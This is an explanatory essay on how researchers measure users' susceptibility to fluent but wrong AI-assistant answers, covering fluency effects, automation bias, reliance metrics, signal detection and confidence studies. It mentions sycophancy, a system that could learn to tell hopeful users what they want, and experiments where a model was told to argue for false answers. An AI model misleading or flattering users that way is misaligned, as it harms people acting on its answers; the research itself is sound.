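# Detecting when users of AI assistants are likely to be swayed by fluent but wrong answers

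## What it means to be vulnerable to a fluent answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in clear, well-organised prose, and some of the answers are wrong. Whether a wrong answer does harm depends partly on who reads it. One user may sense that something is off and look it up, while another, or the same user on a worse day, believes the answer and acts on it. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction would like to distinguish these cases by observing how sure the user was before asking, what the user already knew, and what the user clicks, copies and types. Each such observation is a signal that might indicate cognitive vulnerability, the degree to which a wrong or slanted answer would change a given person's belief or action on a given question more than the answer's evidence warrants.

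An invented case makes the definition easier to examine. A man of 52 wants to take 40,000 out of his pension early to clear a loan. He asks an assistant whether the withdrawal is tax-free, and it says yes, without hedging, in three tidy paragraphs. The answer is wrong because the tax office where he lives treats early withdrawals as income. He withdraws the money and gets a tax bill the following spring.

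### Vulnerable, misled, exploited

Someone who hears this story could say that the man was vulnerable, that the assistant misled him, or that the assistant exploited him. People easily confuse these claims, but each requires different evidence.

Calling the user vulnerable is a claim about how a wrong answer would affect his beliefs. The claim is true or false before the assistant answers, and it would be equally true if the assistant happened to get the tax rule right, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Vulnerability is hard to observe because the user gets only one answer on any single occasion.

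To say that the assistant misled him is to describe an event. The answer has to be false or slanted, and because of it he has to end up believing or doing something worse than he otherwise would have. Suppose he was already certain that early withdrawals are tax-free, and would have taken the money whatever he read. Then he is wrong and the assistant is wrong, but the assistant did not produce his mistake. (It may have removed his last chance of doubting it, which is a smaller effect and harder to measure.)

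Claiming that the system exploited him requires the most evidence. His vulnerability has to be part of the reason the system gave that answer, and the answer has to serve some end other than his. Language models often make ordinary mistakes, so one wrong yes isn't enough to show exploitation. Stronger evidence would be that the system gave unsupported yeses mainly to people likely to accept them, or that the company behind it earned a fee on each withdrawal. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a financial adviser whose bonus depends on what the client buys. Someone designing an advice system with that incentive would want clients to accept more advice and would have no reason to help them tell good advice from bad. This could also happen without anyone planning it. If training rewards answers that users like, a system could end up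 giving hopeful people the answer they hope for.

The man can be vulnerable without being misled, if the answer he believes happens to be right, and he can also be misled without being vulnerable, at least on the definition above. If the assistant had answered his last two hundred tax questions correctly, and he knew this because he had checked them, then believing the next answer was reasonable, and the error was bad luck. The phrase "more than its evidence warrants" excludes such cases, but it is the hardest part of the definition to apply. How much belief a confident paragraph from a chatbot warrants depends on how often the assistant is right about questions of this kind and on what the user could know about its record, and a researcher usually has to estimate both.

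### A person, a question and a moment

A user's vulnerability to a fluent wrong answer depends on the subject and the circumstances. A plumber will recognize a wrong answer about pipe fittings, but he may accept one about his pension if he reads it at midnight after a double shift. He may catch the same pension error at ten in the morning with the provider's letter in front of him.

Some of the things that affect how vulnerable he is change slowly, such as his knowledge of tax and his need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Others, such as tiredness, hurry and wanting the answer to be yes, come and go. Schwarz et al. (2021), reviewing research on how easy or hard thinking feels, make the same distinction between temporary and chronic differences in ability and motivation. Multitasking, lost sleep, depression and poverty all reduce people's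 capacity to process what they read, and the last two can last for years. When people are short of motivation, ability or time, they rely more on how easy something feels to process and less on what it says. They rely more on the content when the topic matters to them personally or when they score high on need for cognition.

There are two reasons to be careful about applying this to chatbots. First, most of the studies behind it used a recall task, in which people listed few or many examples of, say, their own assertive behaviour, and the experimenters compared the effect of what they recalled with the effect of how hard it was to recall. Reading tax advice is a quite different task. Second, opposing influences can act on the same person. The man has 40,000 at stake, which should make him rely more on the content, but he is also exhausted, which should make him rely on it less. Exhaustion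 also makes the text feel harder to read, so it weakens the feeling of ease while making him rely on that feeling more. I would not trust a prediction about him based on the stakes or his exhaustion alone.

### Fluency, automation bias and anchoring

Fluency is the ease with which a text is read and understood, and people tend to take it as a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) isolated this effect by showing 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" and varying the colour of the letters on a white screen. The students judged statements in strong colours such as blue and red true more often than statements in yellow, green or light blue, which were harder to read. They judged the easy-to-read statements true significantly more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones at chance level. The effect was small,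 with a standardised difference of about 0.13, compared with about 0.49 for repeating a statement. But other sources of ease work in the same direction, and some, such as the coherence of a text, matter more for prose.

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that ease of processing is a reliable cue to truth as long as most of the statements a person meets are true. Repetition makes statements easier to process, so under that condition the easy ones will mostly be true. They also describe an experiment by Unkelbach which suggests that people learn the link between ease and truth. In training, participants saw easy-to-read statements that were all false and hard-to-read ones that were all true. Afterwards they judged hard-to-read statements true more often, and the usual preference for easy statements also reversed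 when the ease came from repetition instead of visual contrast. AI assistants can make this cue less reliable in a new way, because they can write a wrong answer about pension tax as smoothly as a right one. A habit that served readers well enough with textbooks and edited newspapers may do very little to help them judge an assistant's answers.

Automation bias concerns where an answer comes from. Mosier and Skitka, who studied pilots and other users of automated aids in the 1990s, described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy paper by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), stresses that people may favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it. In a commission error, the user follows a wrong recommendation, as the man does when he acts on the yes. In an omission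 error, the user fails to do something because the machine did not prompt it, as when the assistant never mentions that the answer depends on the man's age and he never thinks to ask. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency and bias in both novices and experts, and attributed them to a combination of personal, situational and machine characteristics. This fits the view that vulnerability depends on both the person and the moment.

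Anchoring is the influence of a first number or answer on the judgement that follows. In the classic demonstration, from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty*, people watched a wheel of fortune spin and were then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Because an assistant's answer is relevant to the question, some movement towards it is sensible, and it is hard to tell how much of the movement is due to anchoring.

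In the pension case, any of these would lead the man to believe the assistant's "yes", so a researcher could only tell them apart by changing one thing at a time. If he would have doubted the same claim in clumsy prose, the fluency swayed him. If he would have doubted the same prose from a stranger on a forum, the source swayed him. If he would have doubted the answer after first writing down his own, the order mattered.

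### Following right answers and following wrong ones

The simplest way to measure how easily an assistant sways a user is to ask the user many questions whose answers the researcher knows, let the assistant answer each one, and tally the user's responses. Suppose a user gets 100 yes-or-no questions and the assistant answers 80 correctly.

| | User follows the assistant | User does not follow |
|---|---|---|
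| Assistant right (80 questions) | 76: appropriate reliance | 4: underreliance |
| Assistant wrong (20 questions) | 16: overreliance | 4: appropriate reliance |

Overreliance means accepting the assistant's output when it is wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, as do many others. Overreliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and one can exist without the other. For example, a client may distrust the adviser at his bank and still follow the advice because he doesn't expect to get any better.

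Many studies report coarser measures than this table. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas for two popular ones. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the system's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people taking AI advice and found each measure in eight of them. Neither formula accounts for whether the assistant was right. The user in the table has an agreement fraction of 0.92, but so would someone who always decided correctly while working with an assistant that was right 92 times out of 100.

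*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature has not really settled on a definition of "appropriate reliance", but gives the common one as agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is incorrect. This definition judges users by outcome, so accepting a wrong answer counts against them even when no reasonable person would have caught the error. The alternative is to judge the user's strategy. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) lean that way when they describe appropriate reliance as relying on the system where it is accurate, "or more precisely, where it is more accurate than humans". Strategy is closer to what vulnerability means, because a user with a good strategy will still sometimes end up with a wrong belief. Most published numbers measure outcomes, though, which are much easier to count.

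The table above doesn't show how many of the 16 wrong answers that the user followed were ones the user already believed. Schemmer and colleagues argue that a person whom the AI talked out of a correct answer differs, ethically as well as statistically, from a person who would have got it wrong alone. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask the user first, then show the advice, then ask again. The example below adds the same invented user's first answers.

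| Assistant | User's first answer | Questions | User ends on the assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 16 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 6 |

Schemmer and colleagues exclude the rows in which the assistant agrees with the user, because those rows don't show whether the user relied on the assistant, and calculate two measures from the rest. Relative AI reliance is how often users who started wrong and got right advice took it, here 16 of 20, or 0.8. Relative self-reliance is how often users who started right and got wrong advice kept their own answer, here 4 of 10, or 0.4. A perfect score is 1 on both. The assistant therefore demonstrably caused 6 of the 16 accepted errors. In the other 10, it confirmed a mistake the user had already made. This may still have done harm by stopping the user from checking, but a count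 of final answers will not show it.

To measure how often wrong AI answers mislead people, we need to know how well those people would do without AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested people on hard visual puzzles with AI answers that were right six times out of ten. The 20 participants who also saw an explanation written by a language model agreed with 84.2% of the right answers and recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones. "Recovery" meant rejecting the AI's answer and also finding the correct one, and people with no AI solved just 24.6% of the puzzles, so many of the failures to recover would probably have happened anyway. The harm attributable to the AI is probably closer to eight percentage points than to the eighty or so that the recovery rate alone might suggest. Even that estimate is rough, because the 24.6%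 covers all the puzzles, not only those the AI got wrong.

The same team's verbal reasoning task, which used questions from the American law school admission test, had a different result. Compared with showing the answer alone, language-model explanations raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2% and recovery from wrong ones from 27.5% to 47.5%. Readers seem to have got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although they still failed to recover from more than half of the wrong ones.

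### How far a number moves

Some questions have a number for an answer, and then following is a matter of degree. Say the man guesses that his provider charges a fee of 100 for an early withdrawal. The assistant puts it at 200, and he settles on 170. Researchers who study how people take advice summarise such a move as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (170 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.7

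A weight of 0 means that he ignored the assistant, 0.5 that he moved halfway to its number, and 1 that he adopted its number. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. For example, a person who goes from 100 to 105 after advice of 102 gets a weight of 2.5. The formula also requires an initial guess, so it can't be used for someone who saw the assistant's number before forming a view, which is when anchoring is a concern.

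Is 0.7 too much? The formula alone gives no way to tell, but there is a standard benchmark. If his guess and the assistant's are independent and neither errs systematically in one direction, the combination with the smallest expected squared error puts this weight on the advice:

best weight = (his typical error)² / [(his typical error)² + (assistant's typical error)²]

If he is typically off by 30 and the assistant by 10, the best weight is 900/1000, or 0.9, so his 0.7 was slightly too low. If he is typically off by 10 and the assistant by 30, the best weight is 0.1, and 0.7 is far too high. On numerical questions, then, a fairly natural way to define vulnerability is the weight a person gives the advice minus the weight it deserves. The deserved weight is hard to establish because it depends on both typical errors, which a researcher knows for a benchmark quiz but nobody knows for one man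 and one pension fee.

### Discrimination and acceptance bias

For right-or-wrong answers, the cleanest way to separate good judgement from mere willingness comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out faint signals from noise. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who take advice from AI. A right answer plays the part of the signal. Following a right answer counts as a hit and following a wrong one as a false alarm. Two quantities come out:

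discrimination: d′ = z(follow rate when right) − z(follow rate when wrong)

acceptance bias: c = −½ [z(follow rate when right) + z(follow rate when wrong)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 95% becomes 1.64. Discrimination is how well the person tells the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones, and zero means not at all. Acceptance bias is how readily the person accepts answers of either kind. Somewhat counterintuitively, a negative c means a tendency to accept answers and a positive c means a tendency to reject them.

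The invented user followed 76 of 80 right answers (95%) and 16 of 20 wrong ones (80%). That gives d′ = 1.64 − 0.84, or about 0.8, and c = −(1.64 + 0.84)/2, or about −1.2. This user accepts nearly everything but has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Shown a right and a wrong answer side by side, a user with a d′ of 0.8 should pick the right one about 71% of the time. For comparison, two other invented users also follow the assistant 92 times out of 100.

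| User | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | d′ | c | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 13 | 1.9 | −1.3 | 86 |
| B (the user above) | 76 | 16 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 80 |
| C | 74 | 18 | 0.2 | −1.4 | 76 |

The users have the same overall follow rate but behave very differently. User A catches a third of the assistant's mistakes while rejecting almost no correct answers. Someone who accepted every answer would get 80. User B also gets 80, because B rejects one right answer for every wrong one. User C rejects a few answers more or less at random and gets less than 80.

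This is the main reason why a high follow rate does not show vulnerability. When the assistant is right much more often than it is wrong, accepting most of what it offers is good policy, and the better the assistant, the truer that is. Signal detection theory even gives the best setting. With p for the share of answers that are right, and if both kinds of mistake cost the same, the acceptance bias that produces the most correct answers is

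best c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

For user B, with p at 0.8 and d′ at 0.8, that comes to about −1.7, which is more accepting than B is. At that setting B would follow roughly 18 of the 20 wrong answers and get very slightly more questions right overall. I find this result uncomfortable, but the arithmetic is sound, and it means a person can accept nine in ten of an assistant's errors while making the best use of the judgement they have.

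It stops being sound once one error is worse than the other. If accepting a wrong answer is twenty times as bad as needlessly rejecting a right one, the ratio inside the logarithm grows twentyfold, and the best c for the same person rises to about +2.0. B should then accept only about one in twenty right answers on the assistant's word and almost none of the wrong ones, which in practice means looking everything up. Pension tax is plausibly a question of this kind, since a wrong yes costs thousands and a needless check takes a phone call. Someone who accepts answers about pension tax as readily as answers to pub trivia is vulnerable, even though that readiness is fine for trivia.

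Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. They computed follow rates only over cases in which the person and the AI disagreed, which is a stricter basis than the table above. People adopted correct AI advice 34% of the time and rejected incorrect advice 80% of the time, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6. On the same basis, user B follows 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, for a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about −0.5. So the typical person in these studies was poor at telling right advice from wrong and also rather reluctant to follow either. However, most of the advice came from narrow classifiers that output a label or a probability, and the same reluctance may not hold for three well-written paragraphs.

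Looking at both rates together can also change how one reads a published result. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that the researchers had arranged to be wrong half the time. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice and resist it. But relative AI reliance was only 30%. People switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of the cases in which it was right and about 28% of those in which it was wrong, a d′ close to zero, so they resisted wrong advice because they resisted advice in general. When the researchers added explanations that highlighted influential words, switching to right advice rose to 39% and switching to wrong advice to 31%. That is a d′ of roughly 0.2, still very little, and only the increase for right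 advice was statistically significant (barely, at p = 0.05).

Conversely, the headline score can rise only because people accept more answers. If an assistant is right most of the time, anything that makes people accept its answers more often will improve their score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ between right and wrong answers. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

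All of these measures require many answers from the same person, or from people the researcher is willing to treat as alike, and someone who knows which answers were wrong. Even user B's hundred questions give only a rough estimate. With only 20 wrong answers in the set, the data would fit a true d′ anywhere from about 0.2 to about 1.4. The man with the pension asked one question late at night, and a researcher could learn about his vulnerability at that moment only from what he revealed around that question.

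## Confidence: how sure the user is before and after the answer

The most direct signal the man could give is how sure he was before he asked. Suppose a colleague once told him that the tax office counts early withdrawals as income, and he would have given this a 60% chance of being right. That figure is his initial confidence. Several experiments link low initial confidence to switching to an AI's answer. But someone who reasoned perfectly would also switch more often when unsure, so the link does not by itself show faulty reasoning.

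### When a disagreement should change the user's mind

Take a yes-or-no question on which the user is right with probability p and the assistant with probability a, and assume that their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The user is right and the assistant wrong with probability p(1 − a), and the reverse happens with probability a(1 − p). Therefore:

chance that the user is right after a disagreement = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + a(1 − p)]

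With p at 0.6 and a at 0.9, the user and the assistant would disagree on 42 of 100 questions. The user would be right on 6 of those and the assistant on 36, so the user's chance of being right is 6/42, or about 0.14, and he should switch to the assistant's answer. With p at 0.95 and the same assistant, they would disagree on only 14 questions in 100. The user would be right on 9.5 of those, a chance of about 0.68, so he should keep his own answer. The table gives the user's chance of being right in a disagreement for some other values of p and a.

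| User's p | Assistant's a = 0.7 | a = 0.9 | a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.16 |

By this formula, the user should switch whenever a is greater than p. The rule holds even if the user's and the assistant's errors are not independent, for instance because both tend to miss the hard questions. Questions that both get right or both get wrong produce no disagreement, so they don't affect which of the two is more often right when they differ. The table also shows that the better the assistant, the surer a user must be to justify holding out. Against an assistant that is right 99 times in 100, even a user with a p of 0.95 should give way.

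If the man believed that the assistant was right about nine tax questions in ten, and it was, he was right to drop his colleague's version, even though he got the tax bill. In every 100 questions, a perfect reasoner in his position would lose 6 correct answers and gain 36. Low confidence is a sign that a user is open to influence, which does harm only when the assistant is wrong. To show that users are vulnerable, a researcher needs further evidence, such as users switching when their own answer was more likely to be right, or misjudging p or a.

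### What people do when they are unsure

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how far people depart from this rule. In their first three experiments, American undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. Most of them then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an "advisor". The advisor was the language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue as effectively as it could for an assigned answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, it always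 argued against the student's own answer.

In the second experiment, 128 students never learned which answers were correct. They had been very unsure about the fifth question, with an average confidence of 23%, and the advisor persuaded 89% of them. In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Among those who talked to the advisor and got no feedback, 44% switched answers.

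These two figures come from different experiments, and confidence is not all that separates them. The students in the third experiment were always right and the advisor always wrong, while in the second each was right about half the time. That matters less than it might, because the unsure students took false answers about as readily as true ones. A bigger difficulty is that unsure people change their answers anyway. The researchers assumed that a student with no confidence at all would switch half the time by chance. On that assumption just under 40% of the unsure students would have switched without any persuasion, but only about 3% of the sure ones. Subtracting those baselines leaves effects of about 50 and 41 percentage points, which are much closer together than 89 and 44. (The unsure students also had less room to move, so subtraction probably understates the difference.)

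If 0% confidence means a coin toss, then under the formula 23% corresponds to a p of about 0.6 and 95% to a p of about 0.98. A student who thought the advisor was right nine times in ten should therefore have switched in the first case and stayed in the second. By that standard, the 89% switching rate is roughly what good reasoning would produce, and the 44% rate is far too high. The confident students may have thought the advisor almost infallible, or they may have treated its arguments as further evidence. The arguments clearly had an effect, because when the assistant stated its answer without reasons, between 16% and 19% of equally confident students switched.

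A better estimate of what confidence predicts comes from an exploratory analysis of 677 conversations across all four of the team's experiments, the last of which used online participants and a newer model, GPT-5. In every conversation the AI disagreed with the participant, who could not tell from its track record whether it was right this time. Among participants whose first answer was right, the fitted model puts the chance of being talked out of it at 82% for someone 50% confident and 60% for someone 90% confident. Among those who started out wrong, the chance of accepting the correction fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range. Higher confidence therefore gave some protection against being misled, while making participants only slightly less likely to accept a correction. The protection was weak, however, since even participants who were right and 90% confident gave in more often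 than not.

Students who saw the correct answer after each conversation gave less weight to an advisor that had been wrong and more to one that had been right. The researchers assigned this feedback at random in the third experiment. After four wrong answers from the advisor, 21% of the confident students still switched if they had seen the feedback, against 48% if they had not. After four right answers, 67% switched with feedback and 38% without, so the students with the best reason to trust the advisor were also the easiest to talk out of a correct answer. Without feedback, the advisor's record made no detectable difference.

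Unsure students often followed the advisor even after seeing it fail. The first experiment gave feedback to 123 students and ended, like the second, on a question they had been very unsure about. Among those who had just seen the advisor get all four previous questions wrong, 61% adopted its fifth answer. Some switching would be expected by chance, but the excess is hard to justify, because the advisor's record gave students no reason to prefer its answer to their own. All these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the students earned nothing for being right and few assistants are instructed to defend a falsehood.

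In a smaller experiment, one of the studies by Cohen and colleagues, the AI did not argue. The 27 participants, all master's students, solved visual puzzles, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. In the 206 trials in which the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58). Students adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of these trials at the lowest confidence level and 35.9% at the highest.

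That is a strong relationship, and the 95% confidence interval (0.45 to 0.75) is well below 1. But the researchers ran the analysis after the fact, on a small and unusual group of people with backgrounds in science and engineering. They also observed confidence rather than manipulating it, so something else, such as a general readiness to defer, could explain both the low ratings and the switching. Although the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was correct, the odds ratio, like the switch fraction, covers right and wrong answers together. It therefore describes how open people were to the AI, not how often it misled them.

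A trivia tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised for 23 experienced quiz players, reported in *AI, Take the Wheel*, shows how much that distinction matters. On the questions players answered as a team, each team gave its own answer before seeing suggestions from two AI systems. In about half of the cases, the team had no answer or was not confident in it, and it then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. This was reasonable, since the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases and the teams had no answer of their own that they trusted. The teams also got better at choosing between the two systems when those disagreed, picking the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% by the end, an improvement that blind deference would not produce.

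### Misjudging oneself and misjudging the assistant

Unlike an ideal reasoner, a real user has only a feeling about p and a. Calibration is the match between how sure a person is and how often they are right. Researchers measure it by grouping a person's answers by stated confidence and checking what share of each group is correct. Jones and colleagues found that 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The team had picked questions that trip people up, and average accuracy was about what guessing would give, so most people are probably better calibrated on everyday matters. Poor calibration can keep a user from switching answers when they should. A user who feels 95% sure but is right only 55% of the time will hold out against an assistant with an a of 0.9, because the formula gives 0.68 when p is 0.95. The user should switch, because the formula gives only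 0.12 when p is 0.55.

Overconfidence of this kind makes people less likely to accept an assistant's answer, whether it is right or wrong. It doesn't protect them when the assistant confirms their own mistake, and measures based on disagreement leave out these cases. In the trivia tournament, teams with a wrong answer seldom failed to adopt a correct one from an AI system, but the failure rate rose to 64.5% when one of the two AI systems backed the team's wrong answer. Presumably the agreement made the teams more confident in their mistake.

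Users can also misjudge a, how likely the assistant is to be right, and the assistant's prose directly affects this judgment. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. Most participants lacked the expertise to judge the multiple-choice questions, so they had to rely largely on the text. They overestimated the models' accuracy. Part of the overestimate may be due to the choice of questions. The researchers spread these across levels of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, and anyone who expected a normal error rate would have guessed too high.

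Steyvers and colleagues varied how long explanations were and how uncertain they sounded. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. In the formula, padding raises the user's estimate of a, the assistant's accuracy, without changing a itself. Suppose the user's own chance of being right, p, is 0.8, and a is 0.6 for this sort of question. If the two disagree, the user has a 0.73 chance of being right and should keep his answer. But if a long, thorough-looking answer makes him think the assistant is 90% reliable, the same formula gives 0.31, and he switches. His initial confidence would not have helped predict the switch, because it was both high and accurate.

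The same experiments suggest a partial remedy. A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, and these track its accuracy reasonably well, but users don't normally see them. When explanations opened with wording that matched the model's probability, hesitant for a low one and firm for a high one, people's estimates of its accuracy moved closer to the truth, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old, but there is no obvious reason readers would have stopped taking length as a sign of knowledge.

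### Confidence after the answer

Users can become more confident after an AI misleads them. On the final question of the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students' average confidence rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, but their accuracy did not improve (51% before, 47% after). The puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues measured the effects of the AI's answer and its explanation separately. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% and left confidence almost unchanged, at 3.61 out of 5. Reading an explanation then raised confidence to 3.81, a small but statistically significant increase, while accuracy was almost unchanged at 48.8%. In the "cognitive surrender" experiments, people also became more confident after faulty answers.

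High confidence after an answer is poor evidence that the user has checked it. The user may just as easily have been persuaded without checking, and confidence rises in much the same way whether the assistant is right or wrong.

Most of these tasks had a single correct answer, unlike much of what people ask assistants to do. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied a more open task in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. In their first study, 200 American adults planned four events, such as a staff retreat and a camping trip. Before and after each one, they rated their confidence, from 1 to 7, in their own planning and in the AI's information. While planning, they could request a ready-made plan from GPT-4, and did so for 81% of the events.

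People with less confidence in themselves requested the plan more often, and so did people with more confidence in the AI. An increase of one standard deviation in self-confidence cut the odds of a request by about four fifths. Among people who saw the plan, self-confidence barely predicted how closely they copied it. The same increase lowered the similarity between their text and the AI's by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In this task, initial confidence was a much better guide to whether people would consult the AI than to how much they would take from it.

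The researchers had also removed one important step from each AI plan without telling anyone, which is a fair test of whether omissions mislead people. People who planned without the AI included the step in 30% of their plans, compared with 15% for people who requested the AI's plan. Self-confidence did not predict who would include it. The AI's plans were otherwise detailed, so people who used them covered about twice as many of the steps in a model answer (55% against 27%). That detail may have made the missing step harder to notice.

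This first study also seemed to show that AI advice damages calibration. Among people who requested a plan, the more confident ones produced slightly less complete plans. Among those who declined, the more confident ones appeared to produce more complete plans, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no relationship. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.046). Since people chose whether to request a plan, existing differences between the groups could explain the result just as well as the advice itself.

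In the second study, the researchers assigned 300 people at random to see AI plans for two of the four events or to see none, instead of letting them choose. This time, people with more self-confidence wrote more complete plans whether or not they had seen the AI's, and there was no sign that seeing the AI's plans weakened this link. The more self-confident people also included more of the omitted steps, although people who saw the AI's plans again missed more of these steps overall. Merely seeing advice, at least over two short tasks, left people about as well calibrated as before.

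Being randomly assigned to see the AI's plans raised people's confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also raised self-confidence, but the evidence for that is weaker. On average, people who saw the plans ended up no more confident in themselves than people who did not. However, their confidence before the task predicted their confidence afterwards a little less strongly. That would happen if unsure people gained some confidence and sure people lost some, without a general boost. This difference had disappeared by the time people rated themselves for the next event.

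An experiment on logic problems by Fernandes and colleagues (2024) seems to have found a larger effect. According to Colombatto and colleagues, people in that experiment who relied on AI advice became overconfident about their own performance. The task may explain the difference, because someone who follows an argument to its conclusion may easily feel that they reached it themselves, while someone planning a camping trip can see which parts of the plan came from the AI.

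### Asking, reading hedges and timing replies

The confidence figures in these experiments come mostly from asking people how sure they were. These ratings are easy to collect and compare with accuracy, but they are less precise than they look because people use the scale differently. On a two-choice question, one person may use 50% to mean "I'm guessing" while another uses 0%. Jones and colleagues treated 0% as a guess, so anyone who used 50% to mean a guess would appear surer than they were. Ratings on a five-point or seven-point scale don't look like probabilities, but researchers can't put them into the formula.

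Users also have to rate their confidence before they see the answer. A rating given afterwards reflects the reply's effect on them, and the rise from 21% to 76% shows how much the two ratings can differ. This is a serious obstacle in ordinary use, because people open an assistant to get an answer and few would fill in a questionnaire first.

Asking people how sure they are may also change the behaviour being studied. A person who has committed to an answer may defend it, while a person who has just admitted to being unsure may give it up more easily or look it up. The puzzle studies offer a hint of the first effect. People who had to answer alone first reached 49.8% accuracy after they saw the AI's answer. In a separate study by the same team, people who saw the AI's answer from the start reached 53.5% to 60.5%, even though their puzzles were harder. Those who answered first may have clung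 to their own wrong answers, but this is a guess, because the participants, the puzzles and the AI's answers all differed between the studies. Settling it would take an experiment that randomly assigns people to state their confidence or not, then gives them all the same right and wrong advice. None of the experiments described here did that. If commitment does make people hold on to their answers, laboratory studies that ask first will understate how readily people accept wrong answers when nobody asks.

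Researchers can also look for hedges in what users type, which avoids interrupting them to ask how sure they are. For example, "I think early withdrawals count as income, but I'm not certain" gives both an answer and some doubt about it. Steyvers and colleagues note that phrases like "very unlikely" are imprecise as statements of probability but still a simple and effective way to convey uncertainty. Hedging is also partly a matter of manners, since some people write "I might be wrong, but" before saying something they are sure of, and others never hedge. Comparing a message with the same user's earlier messages should therefore work better than counting hedges against a general norm. Hedges may also affect the assistant's answer, because a sycophantic model may agree more readily with a user who sounds certain.

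The main limitation of hedging as a sign of confidence is that users can only hedge a view they state. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues collected, only 59% of participants opened by stating their position, even though all of them had just chosen one. Someone who types "is an early pension withdrawal tax-free?" may have no idea or may be checking something they are nearly sure of. The man in the example could have asked it at 60% confidence or at 95%.

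Researchers could test how well hedges track confidence in at least one setting without running a new experiment. Jones and colleagues have released transcripts of 3,563 conversations, and the participants rated their confidence in every answer beforehand. A researcher could score how tentative each opening message is and see how well the score separates sure participants from unsure ones. Because the correct answers are known, the researcher could also check whether participants who opened tentatively gave in to false answers more often than their confidence ratings alone would predict.

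A slow response can indicate doubt that the user hasn't put into words, since people making simple choices in the laboratory generally answer faster when they are surer. But a quick answer can also come from someone who isn't trying. Jones and colleagues excluded participants who averaged under five seconds a question, on the grounds that they weren't paying attention, and Colombatto and colleagues had a similar rule for plans finished in less than a minute. In a chat, the time before the user's next message includes reading, typing and anything else the user is doing. The assistant has also usually replied before the user has settled on their own answer, in which case there is no decision to time.

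## Prior knowledge: whether the user could catch the error

Users can be sure or unsure for bad reasons. To catch an error, they have to know something that conflicts with it or prompts them to check. The man with the pension could have caught the wrong "yes" in several ways. If he had known the tax rule, he would have seen that the answer contradicted it. If he had known that language models can state one country's rule as though it applied everywhere, he might have doubted the answer without knowing the rule. And if he had known that the tax office publishes its rules and answers questions by phone, he could have checked the answer without knowing anything about tax or language models.

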